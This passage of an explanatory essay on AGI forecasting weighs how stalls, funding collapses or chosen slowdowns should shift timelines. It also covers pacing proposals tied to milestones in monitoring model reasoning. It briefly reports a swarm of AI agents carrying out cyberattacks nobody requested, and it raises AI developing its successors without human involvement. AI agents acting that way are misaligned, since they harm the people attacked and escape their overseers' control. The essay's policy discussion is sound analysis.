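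The wording of the question affects forecasts even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do most professions as well as a typical person by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median date differed by more than 69 years. In the newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, a forecast of its effects on society that sets no date for AGI.

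### How far should a forecast move?

A stall would be evidence on a question that Hassabis has put at roughly 50%, whether one or two big ideas are still missing. Suppose a forecaster starts there. Let a be the probability of seeing some event if an idea is missing, and b the probability of seeing it if none is. Bayes' rule then gives

new chance that an idea is missing = a / (a + b)

The values of a and b in this table are guesses, and a reader can replace them.

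| Event | a | b | New chance that an idea is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining flattens for two years while other methods advance | 50% | 40% | 56% |
| Every method stalls for two years | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Funding collapses after a financial shock | 20% | 15% | 57% |

The forecast should move a long way only for an event that would be surprising if today's methods were sufficient.

If pretraining flattens while other methods advance, a forecaster should push back the expected arrival of human-level agency by perhaps a year or two. For example, if effective compute grows fivefold a year and pretraining contributes a factor of 1.5, losing that contribution would cut growth to 3.3-fold a year. A 1,000-fold increase would then take 5.7 years instead of 4.3. The AI tools people already use would stay in use and keep improving, because developers could continue post-training the base models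 they have.

OpenAI's record is a reason not to lower expectations further when loss stalls. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the loss of its released models barely changed, but their time horizon grew more than 30-fold, from four minutes to a little over two hours. Loss then fell steeply in 2026. To distinguish a real plateau from a pause, a forecaster needs to know the pretraining compute behind each model, preferably for more than one company.

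**If every method stalls**, forecasts should move by much more, though nobody can predict when a new idea will arrive. The 2012 breakthrough in computer vision, the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 came five and seven years apart. Three events are a poor basis for a forecast, but they make a delay of five to ten years a more reasonable first guess than fifty. The delay would be longer if researchers had neglected other approaches.

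After a stall, agents would still write software, prove theorems in a form that a computer can check, and complete about four in ten of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Companies would probably get more out of them each year as prices fell and staff learned what to delegate. People would still have to supply the judgement and check the work.

It is easy to conclude too early that progress has stalled. If time horizons double every four months, they should grow 2.8-fold in six months. METR's measurements can't reliably detect growth that small, since the top of its range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 13 times the bottom. In two years, time horizons should grow 64-fold, and the absence of that much growth would be clear despite measurement error.

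Progress can fall short of expectations without stalling. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but they were nowhere near that. Still, time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was faster than usual even though many users found GPT-5 underwhelming that August.

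How much flat benchmark scores should change someone's AGI timeline depends on why they held it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone can have long timelines and still expect rapid gains on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI. Flat scores would give that forecaster less reason to change their timeline than they would give someone who had extrapolated from the scores. Work inside companies is better evidence for both forecasters, although Naam and METR already disagree about what it implies.

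**A funding collapse** would change the speed of progress more than what today's methods could eventually do. In the earlier example, where a crash halves yearly chip sales, installed computing power still grows 1.9-fold in three years, or 1.24-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a quarter of the old rate. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a time horizon that had doubled every four months would double about every 17. After three years, a one-week horizon would reach about a month, instead of roughly ten years of work under the old trend. The rule was never fitted to a crash, and progress might be slower if developers used their chips mainly to serve paying customers, but the calculation suggests a delay of years with some progress throughout.

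Trained models would still exist if their owners went bankrupt, so people could keep using the abilities models have today. Capital spending and chip orders over several quarters are a better signal of this case than share prices. A forecaster can lower the assumed growth in compute each quarter without waiting three years to see whether the fall meets the definition of a winter.

### A slowdown that developers choose

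Progress could also slow because developers decide to slow it. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face. Amodei wants outside evaluators with employee-like access at every leading company, then agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination between governments worldwide. Training and technical progress would continue.

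OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that pacing is needed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes laws that would include speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human involvement.

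Jakub Pachocki is more specific about what to measure. In the post that published OpenAI's loss figures, he asks developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until people reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He suggests that developers at least have shared rules for testing models by the time loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

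If OpenAI accepted a limit at 0.70, its curve could go flat in 2027 and look just like a technical stall. In a stall, developers spend more and get little for it, whereas in a chosen slowdown they hold back training runs or models that they expect to work. Public commitments, unreleased models and reports from embedded evaluators can show which is happening. If the slowdown were chosen, rivals that did not sign the agreement would also go on improving.

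A limit on loss alone would still allow much of the progress, because a company could comply and still improve its models through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did from 2023 to 2025. But a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz still prefers a limit on perplexity to one on compute, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

A slowdown that developers choose delays the forecast date for human-level agency by about as much as they intend, and it is little evidence about whether a necessary idea is missing. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two". A stricter regime that halved the logarithmic growth rate would reduce fivefold annual growth to 2.2-fold and lengthen the wait for a 1,000-fold increase from 4.3 years to 8.6.

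### More time for safety work, and a sudden restart

Either kind of slowdown would give researchers more time to make AI systems safe. Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, but that today's models provide plenty of evidence about what can go wrong. If progress stalled at the present level, researchers could study those models without stronger ones arriving every few months. A funding collapse would be worse for safety research, because it would also take away salaries and computing power.

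The counter-argument is that computing power would keep accumulating during a stall. Suppose every method stalls for three years, but companies keep buying chips at the present rate because existing models earn money. Installed computing power would grow almost 16-fold. When someone found a better method, developers could move a large part of those chips to training and make up three years of delayed growth in training compute within months. People used to slow progress would have little warning.

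Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of γ gives a rough size for the jump. With unchanged algorithms, 16 times the training compute would multiply the time horizon by about 3.5, equal to about seven months of progress at the recent pace. The new method would add its own gains, which could be much larger. The stored-up compute would multiply the time horizon by only 1.5 to 2.3 after a one- or two-year slowdown, and by about 1.3 after a crash that halved chip sales for three years. The danger of an abrupt restart is therefore greatest when research stalls but spending keeps growing. Pachocki's successive limits could spread out the jump, but only if companies still followed them once a rival had found the better method.
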